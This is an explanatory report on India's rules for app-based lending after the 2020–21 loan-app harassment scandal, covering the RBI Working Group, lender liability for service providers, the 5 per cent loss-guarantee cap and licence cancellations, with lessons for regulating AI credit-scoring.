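# India's Digital Lending Rules and What They Suggest for Regulating AI-Driven Lending

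## The loan-app abuses of 2020 and 2021 and the rules that followed

In digital lending, software handles most of the process, from finding customers and estimating whether they will repay to paying out loans and tracking repayments. It grew quickly on mobile phones in India in the late 2010s. In 2020 and 2021, borrowers complained that instant-loan apps had overcharged them, copied their phone contacts and threatened the people listed. India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), which also supervises banks and finance companies, then issued rules in September 2022 and has reissued them twice since. In outline, only lenders with a legal basis may lend, borrowers must see the full cost before signing, apps may not read borrowers' contacts, and lenders are responsible for every app they use.

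The rules are relevant to artificial intelligence because loan apps typically decide whom to lend to using a credit-scoring model, a statistical or machine-learning system that estimates how likely an applicant is to repay. A government that wants to license automated lending, or require disclosure about it, has to decide whom to license and who pays when software run by one firm harms another firm's customer. India has had to decide both for app loans, with mixed results.

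### One loan, from advertisement to collection

Suppose a shop worker in Pune needs ₹10,000 before payday and searches a phone's app store for "instant loan". The phrase is among the most common searches for such loans, according to the *Report of the Working Group on Digital Lending* (2021), by a committee that the RBI set up in response to the complaints. Other borrowers find loans through text messages, online advertisements, WhatsApp or Telegram. The worker installs a digital lending app (DLA), a mobile or web application through which a lender or its agent offers loans.

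The regulated lender supplies the money and carries the loan on its books. It is a bank, a non-banking financial company (NBFC, a company registered with the RBI to lend or invest without being a bank) or another lender under RBI supervision. Many lenders use a lending service provider (LSP), a firm that acts as their agent in finding borrowers, supporting credit decisions, servicing loans or collecting debts. The LSP may also own the app. Some lenders do without an LSP. Among the NBFCs in the Working Group's survey, 57 per cent of digital lending went through the lender's own channels. Private-sector banks relied far more on outside apps, and the loans they made through those apps were unsecured.

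The worker registers with a phone number and gives the app permission to use parts of the phone. The operator then collects the application form, bank records, mobile top-up history and a credit score from a credit bureau (a "credit information company" in Indian law), which holds the repayment records that lenders send it. A scoring model turns this information into loan offers. The worker picks one, proves identity, often with the national biometric number Aadhaar, and signs electronically. Before the signature, the lender must provide a Key Fact Statement (KFS), a standard summary of the loan's cost and terms. It includes the annual percentage rate (APR), which is the yearly cost as one figure, including interest and the fees that the rules count.

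With narrow exceptions, the RBI's *Reserve Bank of India (Non-Banking Financial Companies – Credit Facilities) Directions* (2025) require NBFCs to pay loans directly into the borrower's own bank account, and the borrower to repay directly into the lender's. The lending service provider (LSP) may not hold the money or control its flow, and the lender pays the LSP's fee. In 2021, by contrast, the Working Group found that loans were often paid into electronic wallets and that many app operators paid out cash through brokers.

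The lender reports the loan to a credit bureau, however small or short the loan is. If the worker falls behind, the lender may assign a recovery agent after telling the worker by email or text message who the agent is. A worker with a complaint goes to the lender first. If the lender rejects the complaint, gives an unsatisfactory answer or doesn't reply within 30 days, the worker can take it to the RBI's complaints portal and its ombudsman scheme.

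### Who may lend

India has no single licence for lending. A bank must register with the RBI under the Banking Regulation Act, 1949, whose definition of banking includes making loans. Any other company must register as an NBFC under the Reserve Bank of India Act, 1934, if finance is its principal business. The RBI considers finance a company's principal business only if financial assets make up more than half of its total assets and income from them makes up more than half of its gross income.

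A company that stays below either threshold can still lend under the Companies Act, 2013. Section 186 limits how much the company can lend relative to its capital and reserves. It also forbids interest rates below the yield on government bonds of similar length, but it sets no maximum rate. The Working Group suspected that some LSPs were lending their own funds this way to stay outside regulation.

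The Constitution gives the states power over moneylenders. Most states have a statute that requires moneylenders to register, lets the state cap interest, and penalises unlicensed lending and the intimidation of debtors. Under one Kerala law, a lender whose harassment leads immediately to a debtor's suicide can be imprisoned for up to five years. Separate laws cover credit societies, mutual-benefit companies that lend to their members, and chit funds (savings clubs whose members take turns to receive the pooled money).

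An LSP needs none of these licences, because the loans it arranges are not its assets. If its partner is a bank or an NBFC, the RBI's outsourcing rules bind the partner and reach the LSP through the contract. The Working Group found no comparable rules for LSPs that worked with other kinds of lender. So an app can be lawful without any RBI-supervised firm behind it, for example if it belongs to a state-licensed moneylender. Here, an unregistered app means one with no regulated or otherwise legally permitted lender behind it. Borrowers have little chance of telling from a phone screen whether an app has such a lender.

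### How the abusive loans worked

The abusive lenders of 2020 and 2021 followed much the same steps as the Pune example, with changes at each stage. They began by choosing their customers. Most lending apps relied on bulk text messages, the Working Group reported, and some operators bought advertisements based on what people were doing on their phones, to reach them when they were most vulnerable.

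The loans were small, unsecured and due within days or weeks. In the Working Group's survey, loans of under 30 days made up 37.5 per cent of NBFCs' digital lending, against 0.7 per cent for banks. Loans of under a week were evidently not confined to the fringe of the market. The RBI's *Guidelines on Digital Lending* (2022), its first rules, set a separate cooling-off period for them (a short time after the loan starts in which the borrower may repay and leave without penalty).

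Lenders deducted fees and interest before paying out, so borrowers received less than they owed. Lenders also quoted rates by the week or month, which hid how much these deductions added to the cost of such short loans. The Working Group recorded the weekly and monthly quotes, and also found lenders charging a full month's interest on loans they had paid out partway through the month. It proposed that lenders charge interest only in arrears and collect no undisclosed fees.

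A borrower who could not raise the whole sum in time could end up taking another loan or paying for an extension. The Working Group called lending meant to generate a constant stream of fees a "debt treadmill", and complained that the RBI's existing code for fair lending did not explicitly advise against it.

Borrowers gave the apps access to their phones at registration, before any loan existed, and about 21 per cent of the apps asked to read the contact list. After a missed payment, collectors used the contacts and photographs to harass the borrower, friends and family. Some threatened police complaints or legal action, real or invented. According to *RBI Spots 600 Illegal Lending Apps Out Of 1,100 Available*, a report in the Indian business publication Inc42, some lenders also failed to record settlements, so borrowers who had paid could still face demands.

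These lenders used borrowers' contact lists roughly as mortgage lenders use collateral. Several had no field collectors and no security to seize, and the Working Group noted that they did little to check borrowers' creditworthiness or existing debts. Such checks matter less to a lender that expects to recover its money by embarrassing borrowers in front of their contacts. The Working Group compared these lenders to the microfinance lenders of 2010, which had also pursued growth without regard to what borrowers could afford, but thought the potential harm was wider this time because technology amplified it.

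Regulated lenders were already barred from much of this conduct. The RBI's outsourcing rules prohibited lenders and their agents from publicly humiliating debtors, making anonymous or threatening calls, or intruding on the privacy of a debtor's family, referees and friends. In June 2020, months before the worst of the complaints, the RBI sent banks and NBFCs a circular reminding them that these duties applied to loans from digital platforms. But the rules did not reach lenders outside the RBI's supervision, and the RBI paid too little attention to the small NBFCs it did supervise.

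### Complaints, police referrals and deaths

The RBI warned the public about unauthorised loan apps on 23 December 2020 and invited complaints through Sachet, its portal for reports of unlawful finance. The portal received about 2,562 complaints about lending apps between January 2020 and March 2021. Monthly complaints reached 919 in December 2020 and fell to 250 by March. The Working Group acknowledged that the warning itself partly caused the December peak, so the monthly figures are a poor guide to when the abuse was worst. The complaints are more useful for identifying who was responsible. Most concerned apps promoted by companies, unincorporated bodies and individuals that the RBI did not regulate. Another large share concerned apps in partnership with NBFCs, especially NBFCs with assets below ₹1,000 crore (₹10 billion).

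Police forces in Hyderabad and Chennai, the Intelligence Bureau (India's domestic intelligence agency) and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent Google lists of apps to examine. The Working Group published the outcome for each list.

| Reporting authority | Apps or links | Removal for breach of policy | Removal pending documents | Withdrawal by developer | Compliant | Other |
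|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberabad police, Hyderabad | 115 | 58 | 10 | 17 | 17 | 13 |
| Rachakonda police, Hyderabad | 17 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Chennai police | 17 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Intelligence Bureau | 214 | 115 | 12 | 24 | 63 | 0 |
| Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | 27 | 14 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 8 |

The authorities filed 390 reports, and Google removed 205 of the apps outright for breaking its policies. It found 88 compliant, including 63 of the 214 on the Intelligence Bureau's list, but this means they complied with its store policies, not necessarily with Indian lending law. The totals count reports rather than distinct apps, and the same app could appear on several lists. The Rachakonda and Chennai rows are identical, and the outcomes in the ministry's row add up to two more than the number it reported. Even so, the table shows how much of the early enforcement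 relied on a private company's rules for its own store.

Press reports linked the harassment to deaths. *RBI group set to submit report on digital lending*, from the personal-finance outlet Money9, attributes the creation of the Working Group to a spate of suicides, allegedly over public shaming and blackmail by online lenders. The Working Group was more cautious. It cited "dubious business conduct" that had come to the notice of the RBI, the police and the public, and observed that mistreatment could lead borrowers without a working complaints channel "to take extreme steps". It gave no figure for the deaths. On this evidence, the claim that harassment caused particular suicides is a serious but unproven allegation.

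### What the Working Group did and found

The RBI set up its Working Group on Digital Lending on 13 January 2021. Its members were four RBI officials and two outsiders, one formerly with a financial technology firm and the other the founder of a cybersecurity company. The group met four times by 1 April, took submissions from 36 organisations and official bodies, held ten formal meetings with interested parties, reviewed foreign rules and surveyed 76 banks and 75 NBFCs. In the survey, 48 banks and 13 NBFCs said they did no digital lending.

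Digital lending was a small part of the lending covered by the RBI report's survey. The banks in the sample lent ₹1.12 lakh crore (₹1.12 trillion) digitally and ₹53.08 lakh crore by conventional means, so digital loans made up about 2 per cent of the total. For the NBFCs the figures were ₹0.23 lakh crore and ₹1.93 lakh crore, or nearly 11 per cent. Digital disbursements across the sample grew quickly, however, rising more than twelvefold between 2017 and 2020. One sentence in the report gives digital lending as 75 per cent of banks' total assets and 10 per cent of NBFCs', but a later passage makes clear that these are the shares of each sector's assets that the sample covered.

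In its best-known finding, the group counted about 1,100 distinct loan apps available to Indian Android users across some 81 app stores between 1 January and 28 February 2021. It found them by searching for keywords such as "loan", "instant loan" and "quick loan", and classed about 600 as illegal. Later press accounts repeat these numbers accurately, but the numbers are less informative than they seem. The group never defined "illegal". If the 21 per cent of apps that asked for contacts come from the same set of 1,100, they number only about 230, so the word cannot mean "harvests contacts". A footnote credits the method to a single member, Rahul Sasi, the cybersecurity founder. The report has no figures for how many people used the 600 apps or how much they borrowed.

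The group's explanation of why supervision had failed is firmer and more useful for designing rules. Most of the offending apps had no link to any regulated lender, and the NBFCs behind some of the others were small and lightly supervised. Effective deterrence needed several agencies to act together, and no mechanism for that existed. Some registered NBFCs did not have a website, and one regulated lender in the survey was working with 36 apps at once. The ombudsman scheme for NBFCs covered only deposit-takers and companies with assets of at least ₹1 billion, which left out the small firms that made most of the small digital loans.

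The group also described a "rent-an-NBFC" model, in which an LSP promises to cover the lender's first losses on the loans it brings in (the RBI now calls this a default loss guarantee, or DLG). The loans are on the NBFC's books, but the LSP bears the risk and in effect runs the lending, without the capital that a regulated lender must hold. The group wanted the RBI to forbid such guarantees from unregulated firms.

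The working group made 26 recommendations and 17 suggestions, which were more tentative. To deal with unregistered apps, it proposed a Banning of Unregulated Lending Activities Act and a Digital India Trust Agency, which would verify lending apps before any store could distribute them. It also proposed an industry-wide self-regulatory organisation with a blacklist of lending service providers. It declined to recommend a hard cap on the APR. RBI (2021) published the report on 18 November and took comments until the end of that year.

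### The decision of August 2022

The RBI responded on 10 August 2022 with *Recommendations of the Working group on Digital Lending* (2022). The RBI started from the principle that only firms it regulates, or firms permitted under another law, may lend. It divided digital lenders into those it regulates, those that lend lawfully under another statute, and those that lend under no law. The new framework covered the first group and their LSPs. The RBI left the second group to their own regulators, who "may consider" similar rules, and referred the Working Group's suggestions for the third group to the central government.

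The RBI sorted the proposals in a similar way. Those it accepted for immediate implementation were mainly ones it could impose through its own licence-holders: direct payment between the bank accounts of lender and borrower, the KFS with its APR, a cooling-off period, a named complaints officer, limits on phone data, storage of data in India, and reporting of every app loan to the credit bureaus. It accepted others in principle but wanted to study them further. These included technical standards for apps, the self-regulatory organisation, a review of NBFCs that held permission for digital lending but did not use it, the treatment of loss guarantees, and audits of the algorithms that decide on credit.

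Most of the measures that dealt directly with unregistered apps went to the government. The RBI did act at once on one of them, making unauthorised lending apps a regular agenda item at the State Level Coordination Committees, where agencies coordinate. The measures sent to the government included the proposed Act, the app-verification agency, stricter identity checks for SIM cards and better detection of shell finance companies. They also included the proposal to restrict lending through apps to authorised lenders. The RBI had just said its own framework rested on that principle, but the detailed rules it went on to write bound only the lenders it supervised and, through them, their LSPs.

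Most complaints had come from apps the RBI did not regulate, and the decision left those apps largely to other authorities and to laws that Parliament had not yet passed. The RBI's defenders could argue that a regulator has to start with the firms it can reach, and that the conduct of small NBFCs was a real part of the problem. The Working Group also hoped that a larger formal market would crowd out fringe lenders.

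### From the 2022 guidelines to the text now in force

The RBI issued the detailed guidelines on 2 September 2022. They applied at once to new loans, while lenders had until 30 November to bring existing ones into line. Their legal basis was the RBI's power under five statutes to direct banks, NBFCs, housing finance companies, factoring companies and credit bureaus. The later steps were these:

| Date | Step | Present status |
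|---|---|---|
| 2 September 2022 | Guidelines on digital lending | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
| 8 June 2023 | Guidelines on DLGs, which allow them up to a cap | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
| 15 April 2024 | Circular on the KFS for loans and advances | NBFCs now follow the KFS rules in their own conduct rulebook |
| 8 May 2025 | Digital Lending Directions ("the 2025 Directions") | Withdrawn in November 2025 |
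| 28 November 2025 | Separate rulebooks for each type of lender | In force; NBFC text last updated on 15 July 2026 |

The RBI disagreed with its Working Group on loss guarantees. It capped them at 5 per cent of the money disbursed from the loan portfolio they cover, rather than banning them.

The *Reserve Bank of India (Digital Lending) Directions, 2025* merged the 2022 and 2023 guidelines and added two duties. A lending service provider that works with several lenders must show the borrower all the matching offers, and every regulated lender must report its apps for a public list. The RBI also set the minimum cooling-off period at one day for every loan; in 2022 it had required three days for loans of a week or longer.

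The 2025 Directions lasted less than seven months as a separate document. In November the RBI reorganised the instructions that its Department of Regulation administers into 244 Master Directions, its term for consolidated rulebooks, covering 11 types of institution. The RBI's *Reserve Bank of India issues Consolidated Master Directions* (2025) describes this as a transfer of existing instructions on an "as-is" basis. The same day the RBI repealed 9,445 circulars, and its *Circulars withdrawn by the Department of Regulation* lists the 2025 Directions among them. Anyone who looks up the law by its best-known name will therefore find a repealed document, though most of its content remains in force.

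The current digital-lending rules for NBFCs are in Chapter III of the Credit Facilities Directions, which the RBI last updated on 15 July 2026. Most of the chapter repeats the 2025 Directions with "NBFC" in place of "regulated entity", but its restrictions on loss guarantees omit the ban on guarantees for revolving credit that the RBI had included in May 2025. The move also introduced an error in the definition of an LSP, which requires payment companies that act as LSPs to comply with Chapter IV, on loans against gold and silver. The RBI must have meant the digital-lending chapter.

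Under the RBI's *Consolidation of Regulations* (2025), action the RBI took or began under a repealed instruction continues under that instruction. For example, the September 2022 guidelines still govern a case the RBI opened in 2023 over a lender's apps.

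## Making the regulated lender answer for the app

The RBI chose to regulate the lender and leave the lender to control the app firm, although some who wrote to its Working Group had asked it to license every loan app or every firm behind one. Under the RBI's current rules for NBFCs, a lender that uses an LSP remains "fully responsible and liable for all acts and omissions of the LSP", and no contract with the LSP can reduce the lender's legal duties.

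So if an LSP's collector threatens the shop worker in Pune, the RBI acts against the NBFC that made the loan. The worker's complaint also goes to the NBFC. LSPs that deal with borrowers must name a complaints officer, but the RBI's *Digital Lending Guidelines* (2023), a set of questions and answers, makes the lender responsible for resolving complaints about all its LSPs, including those the borrower never deals with.

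The RBI's definition of an LSP includes agents that provide "services incidental to underwriting and pricing", so a firm that only supplies a credit-scoring model can be an LSP. In a foreword to Khaitan & Co's *Fintech Round-Up 2025* (2026), Jatinder Handoo, chief executive of the industry body Unified Fintech Forum, similarly lists "the vendor whose model quietly prices someone's loan" among the unlicensed firms that now have obligations under the 2025 rules.

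### What the lender must do

The lender begins with a written contract that sets out each side's roles, rights and obligations. The contract matters more here than in ordinary outsourcing because it is the main way the RBI's requirements bind a firm the RBI does not license. The Working Group had suggested a uniform contract drafted by the proposed self-regulatory organisation, but the RBI prescribes none, so the parties negotiate their own.

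Before signing, the lender must carry out "enhanced due diligence" on the LSP, considering its technical capabilities, privacy policies and data storage, fairness towards borrowers, past conduct and ability to comply with the law. The RBI's August 2022 list, as set out in Vinod Kothari Consultants' *RBI Regulations on Digital Lending*, did not include past conduct.

After hiring an LSP, the lender must periodically review the LSP's conduct against the contract and take "appropriate action" if it breaches the terms. The lender must also adopt a policy for monitoring the loans that LSPs bring in, which gives it evidence that doesn't depend on what the LSPs report. If an LSP were recruiting people who could not repay, for example, the lender would see early defaults rise in its own records. Where the LSP collects debts, the lender must guide the LSP's collectors and make sure they follow the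 RBI's rules on recovery.

The RBI added the express requirements for a written contract, action on breaches and portfolio monitoring in May 2025, according to *RBI (Digital Lending) Directions, 2025* (2025), an analysis by the Indian law firm AZB & Partners.

The RBI's digital-lending chapter lets the lender decide how often to review its LSPs and what action is appropriate. The lender must list its LSPs and their functions on its website, but it need not publish the results of its reviews, so a borrower or journalist cannot find out whether it has ever disciplined one.

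### Who may touch the money

The rules on payments and fees leave less to judgement, and an inspector can check compliance against bank records. Loans and repayments must pass directly between the lender's account and the borrower's, as in the Pune example. The RBI also forbids pooled accounts and indirect control of the funds by third parties, and the LSP may not charge the borrower a separate fee.

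These rules address two of the abuses of 2020 and 2021. An LSP that never holds the money cannot take a cut before the borrower receives it. It also cannot keep a repayment and then demand it again, because the borrower's bank has a record of a transfer to the lender. The lender may still charge its own fees if it discloses them in the KFS.

The RBI allows these exceptions:

| Exception | Condition |
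|---|---|
| Payments governed exclusively by a legal or regulatory mandate | The mandate may come from the RBI or another regulator |
| Co-lending, where regulated lenders fund a loan together | Money may pass between the lenders, but no third party may control it |
| Loans for a specific purpose | The lender pays the final recipient's bank account directly, for example a college's |
| Salary advances | The employer may deduct the repayment from wages and send it from its own account to the lender's |
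| Cash collection from borrowers in default | The lender credits the full sum to the borrower's account the same day and pays the collector's fee itself |

Cash collection is the riskiest of these because a collector meets a borrower in default in person, with no automatic record of the payment. The RBI says it allowed cash to give lenders operational flexibility. In its 2023 answers, it permitted cash collection only where "absolutely necessary". In the 2025 Directions, it relaxed this to "wherever necessary", and the lender still decides when that is. But the RBI also required the lender to credit the payment in full on the same day, which a borrower can at least check against an account statement.

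The industry's early objections were mostly about scope. NASSCOM, India's technology industry association, complained that the 2022 guidelines left it unclear whether payment aggregators (firms that process payments for merchants) could help pay out and collect loans. The RBI answered that the guidelines did not cover firms offering only payment services, but that a payment aggregator also acting as an LSP had to comply. The Working Group had wanted lenders to be able to pay into the electronic wallets of people without bank accounts, provided the wallet company had fully verified their identity. Vinod Kothari Consultants noticed that the RBI's August 2022 text mentioned only bank accounts. The current rules do the same, which makes it hard for someone with only a wallet to take out an app loan lawfully.

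### Renting a licence

Lender liability depends on the lender being a real business with something to lose. In the "rent-an-NBFC" lending that the Working Group described, the NBFC collects a fee for the use of its name, while the app firm chooses the borrowers and sets the terms.

The best-documented example is Kudos Finance, an NBFC investigated by the Enforcement Directorate, India's agency for money-laundering and foreign-exchange offences. According to the agency, Kudos had very little capital of its own, hardly any staff and no app. It took large "security deposits" from app firms, opened a separate merchant account with payment companies for each app, and put the firm's deposit into that account for the app to lend out. The agency concluded that Kudos was "only lending its license". Inc42's *NBFC Kudos Finance’s Assets Attached In INR 568 Cr Predatory Loan Apps* reports that the agency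 regards the entire profit of ₹568 crore as the proceeds of crime.

The Hindu's *ED attaches ₹86.65 crore in micro-loans fraud case* names three NBFCs besides Kudos in the same investigation, which concerned loans of seven to 30 days. In a separate case that began with harassment complaints to police in Bengaluru, the Enforcement Directorate alleged that app firms were illegally running the lending business behind X10 Financial Services, Track Fin-ed and Jamnadas Morarjee Finance. These are investigators' allegations, not court findings, but they closely match the arrangement the Working Group had described in general terms.

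According to the Enforcement Directorate, app firms backed by Chinese money approached "defunct" NBFCs to rent their registrations because the firms were unlikely to get a licence from the RBI, Outlook Business reports in *Fintech Companies, NBFCs Funded By Chinese Money Generated Rs 950 Crore*. The journalist Manojit Saha, in *Enforcement Directorate wants RBI to block NBFCs on a Chinese string*, writes that a licence was not difficult to obtain, since an applicant needed only ₹2 crore of its own funds. Both accounts can be true if the obstacle was the firms' ownership rather than the capital. Saha also reports that the agency gave the RBI a list of 40 NBFCs that it believed were fronts and asked it to cancel their licences.

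### How the 5 per cent cap works

Since June 2023 the RBI has capped default loss guarantees (DLGs) at 5 per cent of the money lent from a fixed pool of loans.

Suppose an NBFC lends ₹100 crore through an LSP and borrowers default on 8 per cent of it. Leave aside interest, and assume the NBFC recovers nothing. If the LSP has guaranteed all losses, it pays ₹8 crore and the NBFC loses nothing. Under the cap the LSP pays ₹5 crore and the NBFC loses ₹3 crore, which is more than the entire ₹2 crore of capital that Saha says was enough for a licence. The cap matters more as defaults rise:

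| Defaults on ₹100 crore | LSP's loss, full guarantee | NBFC's loss, full guarantee | LSP's loss, 5% cap | NBFC's loss, 5% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | ₹4 crore | 0 | ₹4 crore | 0 |
| 8% | ₹8 crore | 0 | ₹5 crore | ₹3 crore |
| 20% | ₹20 crore | 0 | ₹5 crore | ₹15 crore |

An NBFC that stands to lose ₹15 crore has a strong reason to find out who the app lends to. But if defaults are 4 per cent, the cap changes nothing, and the NBFC can still be a passive partner that bears no loss. The cap therefore works best against careless lending to people who cannot repay, and does much less about an LSP that picks reliable borrowers and treats them badly.

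The RBI has added rules to keep the guarantee within its limit. The LSP must back the guarantee with cash, a pledged bank deposit or a bank guarantee. The parties cannot swap loans in and out of the pool, and the lender must call on the guarantee before a loan is more than 120 days overdue. The RBI's *Guidelines on Default Loss Guarantee in Digital Lending* (2024), another set of questions and answers, gives the example of a lender that has paid out ₹20 crore and so has ₹1 crore of cover. Borrowers default on ₹2 crore, and the lender uses up the cover. The lender later recovers ₹1 crore, but the cover stays at zero.

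The cap applies to any such guarantee, "called by whatever name", and to implicit guarantees. A "security deposit" like those in the Kudos case would therefore probably count if its purpose was to cover defaults, and it could be no more than ₹5 crore on ₹100 crore of loans. The money rules deal with the other part of the arrangement, in which the app firm's own cash went out as loans through an account dedicated to its app. Under the cap alone, the app firm could still lend its own money in the NBFC's name, and under the money rules alone, it could still take on all the risk by guaranteeing the NBFC's loans.

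The rules leave two incentives in place. The RBI sets no limit on what a lender may pay an LSP, so an app firm can still take most of the income from the loans. A borrower also still owes the full debt after the LSP has paid the lender under the guarantee, and the lender may share later recoveries with the LSP. An LSP that also collects debts can therefore have its own money at stake when it chases a borrower.

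The cap was a compromise between the Working Group's proposed ban and existing practice. Trilegal's *RBI working group report on digital lending*, an Indian law firm's analysis, warned that a ban could significantly affect established businesses in which LSPs carried credit risk. One submission to the Working Group had proposed a cap of about 15 to 20 per cent, modelled on the capital that lenders must hold. In August 2022 the RBI told lenders to apply its securitisation rules to such guarantees while it considered the matter. Its guidelines and answers do not explain why it chose 5 per cent. The RBI still treats such guarantees as prohibited "synthetic securitisation" (passing on the risk of loans without selling them), except in digital lending and, since August 2025, co-lending.

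The RBI has also changed how lenders must account for the guarantees. In May 2025 it told NBFCs to ignore them when calculating provisions, the money a lender sets aside for expected losses. Angel One's *RBI Reinstates Default Loss Guarantees Framework for NBFCs* reports that SMFG India Credit's profit fell by 44 per cent in the 2025 financial year after it set aside another ₹115 crore, and Credit Saison India's fell by 22 per cent after it set aside ₹178 crore. In February 2026 the RBI reversed this, allowing NBFCs to count a guarantee that is integral to the loan's terms and requiring them to recalculate their provisions each time they draw on it.

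### The case for a single accountable party

A borrower may deal with an app, a scoring firm and a collector without knowing that they are separate companies. Under the RBI's rules, the borrower does not have to work out which company caused a harm, because the lender is responsible for all its agents. The lender is also well placed to control them, since it pays their fees and can end their contracts. Handoo writes that members of the Unified Fintech Forum used to ask whether they were allowed to do something, and now ask who is responsible if it goes wrong.

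The design also needed no new law, because the RBI already had the power to direct banks and NBFCs. Licensing LSPs directly would probably have required Parliament to act, since the RBI's Working Group concluded that they do not carry on the business of a financial institution as the RBI Act defines it. The RBI issued its rules within a month of announcing its decision.

One submission to the Working Group urged the RBI to hand some of the work of regulating apps to a regulated lender "as its sub-agent" and to hold that lender responsible, which is almost exactly the approach the RBI later took. Another argued that LSPs under contract to banks and NBFCs needed no further licence, and that the authorities should give priority to unlicensed lenders.

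### The case against

The industry's main complaint has been cost. When the RBI announced the framework in August 2022, companies told Business Standard that it would raise their compliance costs, complicate their operations and briefly slow their growth. Two industry associations, the Fintech Association for Consumer Empowerment and the Digital Lenders Association of India, planned to ask the RBI to clear up ambiguities. More recently, Handoo has complained that the burden falls unevenly, because a large NBFC can build a compliance department fairly quickly but a twenty-person team working through a bank cannot. The Forum says it wants practical timelines and "clarity on who is responsible when four parties touch one transaction", not weaker rules. The RBI is fairly clear about who is liable to the regulator, but the lender and its LSPs still have to divide the cost among themselves by contract.

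Some borrowers may also find it harder to get loans. *Spark in the game*, an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, argues that guarantees made it commercially viable to lend to people whom lenders had neglected, including those buying vehicles for local transport. It also acknowledges that many NBFCs used the guarantees to get around provisioning rules. Unregistered apps avoid the costs of the rules because they have no regulated lender for the RBI to hold liable. That gives them a price advantage over firms that obey the law, and tighter rules on lenders could widen it.

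A more basic objection is that the RBI sees the LSP mainly through the lender. An LSP with ten lenders may face ten separate reviews, each covering only part of its business. The RBI has partly addressed this for guarantees by requiring the LSP's auditor to certify its total commitments across all lenders, but it has done nothing similar for conduct. The digital-lending chapter does not require a lender that drops an LSP for mistreating borrowers to warn the others, so the next lender may have little information about the LSP's past. The Working Group had suggested separate rules for customer-facing agents and an industry blacklist.

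The Working Group consulted consumer groups, among others, but published the submissions without names, so the consumer groups' views can't be identified. The submission most critical of rented licences proposed a "true lender" test, based on who is named to the borrower as the lender, who shares the risk, who underwrites the loan, who signs up and identifies the customer, and who services the loan. A firm that met any of the first three criteria would need its own registration. A firm that only signed up customers, or only serviced loans, could stay under the outsourcing rules. Under that test, a company that only made credit decisions with a scoring model would need its own registration, whereas the RBI's design lets it remain an agent.

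The design works least well when the regulated lender is itself weak. According to the investigators, Kudos had neither the staff nor the desire to review its partners, and its income depended on them. Making such a company fully liable adds little if it has little capital and does not expect the RBI to look closely. One submission to the Working Group called for closer monitoring of lenders the RBI already regulated, and for the RBI to cancel the licences of those that flouted its rules.

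## Sanctions against registered lenders

Making a lender liable for its apps gives it a reason to control them only if it expects the RBI to act on misconduct. Under the Reserve Bank of India Act, the RBI can fine an NBFC, order it to stop making new loans until it corrects a fault, or cancel its registration, which ends its right to lend. The RBI has used all three powers against companies that lend through apps, and it announces each case in a short press release.

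### Cancelled registrations

Between February 2022 and September 2025 the RBI cancelled the registrations of at least 14 NBFCs for misconduct in app lending. The first was PC Financial Services, which lent mainly through an app called Cashbean. The RBI found that the company had grossly violated its rules on outsourcing and identity checks, and had charged usurious interest and fees "in an opaque manner". When collecting debts, the company had also used the logos of the RBI and the Central Bureau of Investigation, India's federal investigating agency, without permission, which could well have led borrowers to believe that the state was pursuing the debt.

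| Date | Lender | Apps or service providers | Conduct found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2022 | PC Financial Services | Cashbean | Usurious and opaque charges, misuse of official logos, breaches of outsourcing and identity-check rules |
| 25 May 2022 | UMB Securities | Fastapp Technologies | Excessive interest, harassment, breaches of outsourcing and fair-practice rules |
| 25 May 2022 | Anashri Finvest | Mrupee, Kush Cash, Karna Loan, Mr Cash, FlyCash, More | As for UMB Securities |
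| 25 May 2022 | Chadha Finance | Wifi Cash | As for UMB Securities |
| 25 May 2022 | Alexcy Tracon | Badabro | As for UMB Securities |
| 25 May 2022 | Jhuria Financial Services | MoNeed, MoMo, CashFish, Kredipe, RupeeLand, Rupee Master | As for UMB Securities |
| 13 February 2023 | Kudos Finance | Flashcash, Panyun Technologies, Bornbrave Technologies | As for UMB Securities |
| 13 February 2023 | Credit Gate | Digipeergo Tech, Sky Line Innovation Technology | As for UMB Securities |
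| 29 April 2024 | Acemoney | 34 apps, among them ActLoan, QuickRupee and Cash Dove | Excessive interest, failure to keep customer information confidential, outsourcing breaches |
| 8 July 2024 | Star Finserv | Progcap | App firm appraised credit, approved loans and had complete access to customer data; no loan papers in borrowers' own language |
| 21 January 2025 | X10 Financial Services | 31 firms, with apps including WeRupee, Cashcred, Moneytab, Mitrcash and iRupee | App firms appraised credit, set interest rates and checked identities; no due diligence on them |
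| 29 May 2025 | N.Y. Leasing | Shine Loan, Curry Cash | App firm found and vetted customers, paid out loans and collected repayments |
| 22 September 2025 | Datta Finance and Trading | KinCash, DoLoan and the lender's own ZestCash | App firm found and vetted customers, and paid out, serviced and recovered loans |

The remaining case is Rhino Finance. The RBI cancelled its registration soon after those of Kudos and Credit Gate, for the same reasons.

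The RBI relied at least partly on its outsourcing rules in all 14 cases. It didn't cite the digital-lending guidelines in any of them, and it cancelled the first six registrations before issuing those guidelines. So the RBI seems to have had enough legal power over registered lenders during the abuses of 2020 and 2021.

The RBI's reasons for sanctions changed over time. In 2022 and early 2023 they were largely about how companies treated borrowers. *Reserve Bank cancels Certificate of Registration (CoR) of five NBFCs* (2022) and *Reserve Bank cancels Certificate of Registration (CoR) of two NBFCs* (2023) use the same paragraph on excessive interest and "undue harassment" for all the lenders they cover. In April 2024 the RBI still cited excessive interest against Acemoney, but from July 2024 its main objection was that the lender had outsourced its own work to an app firm.

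X10 is the closest precedent for credit-scoring models. RBI (2025) objected that X10 had outsourced "core decision-making functions such as credit appraisal, fixing of rate of interest", but did not allege harassment or overcharging. *Reserve Bank cancels Certificate of Registration of Star Finserv India Limited* describes a similar case. An NBFC can therefore lose its registration for letting another firm decide who gets a loan, whether or not the decisions were bad.

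But the limit is unclear. The RBI's *Reserve Bank cancels Certificate of Registration of M/s N.Y.Leasing Private Limited* (2025) includes finding customers and collecting repayments among the "core" functions, and its *Reserve Bank cancels Certificate of Registration of Datta Finance and Trading* (2025) has a similar list. Yet the RBI's definition of an LSP allows it to do both. Perhaps the RBI objected to the app firm doing nearly everything, but it did not explain. A lender that buys a credit score and makes its own decision is probably safe, while one that approves whatever an outside model approves is less clearly so.

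The RBI did not say in any of these cases when the misconduct began or when it found out. A rough starting point for measuring the delay is December 2020, when complaints about loan apps peaked. The RBI cancelled PC Financial Services' registration 14 months after that, the five small NBFCs' after 17 months, Kudos's and Credit Gate's after 26, and X10's after 49. These intervals may overstate the delay in the later cases, where the misconduct could have started after 2020.

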